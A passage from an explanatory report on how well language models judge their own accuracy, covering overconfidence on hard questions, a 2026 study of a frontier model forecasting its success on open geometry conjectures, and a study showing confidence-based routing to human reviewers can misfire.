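The two groups' guesses were almost equally accurate, but the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better at judging how accurate their guesses were. This is the clearest sign that some advances improve a model's confidence estimates without making its answers much more accurate. The reasoning models also tended to be newer and larger than the others, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

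All the models together were still badly overconfident when the task was hard. For guesses that had to be within a year of the truth, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual chance of being right was 9.6%. Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain this, since the questions differed only in the size of the allowed error. Michael and colleagues point out that people show the same pattern, and that it arises whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. Many questions that nobody can check are also very hard, so confidence estimates for them may well be too high.

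In research mathematics, a model's confidence can be tested on questions that were still open when it gave its estimates. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study shapes. The model had to state its chance of settling each one, and could include only those where that chance was at least 50%. It then worked on them for about three weeks, with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. A computer program checked the proofs, so the verdicts did not depend on anyone's opinion.

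| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's stated chances of success implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. Few mathematicians could have solved nine open problems in three weeks, but the model's estimates had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for saying "50%" every time. The model often reduced a conjecture to a simpler statement and treated that as nearly a proof, but the simpler statement was sometimes just as hard to prove.

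The model's ranking of the problems was more accurate than its stated probabilities. When a problem it solved is compared with one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. With only nine successes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, and several of the nine were solved with the same argument. Someone who had worked only on the 17 problems rated at 75% or more would have found four of the nine solutions.

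The model's choice of problems doesn't explain the gap, since a calibrated forecaster would still solve about 62% of the problems it rated at 62% on average. But the list can't show how the model behaves on problems it rates as unpromising. Khaitan and colleagues also did not fix the amount of work on each problem, so more time might have produced more solutions.

Even the ranking can fail in general-purpose models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell a teenager's writing from other people's. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when they were wrong. A common safeguard is to send a model's least confident answers to a human reviewer and accept the rest. For Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, this would have tended to send the correct answers to the reviewer and accept the mistakes.
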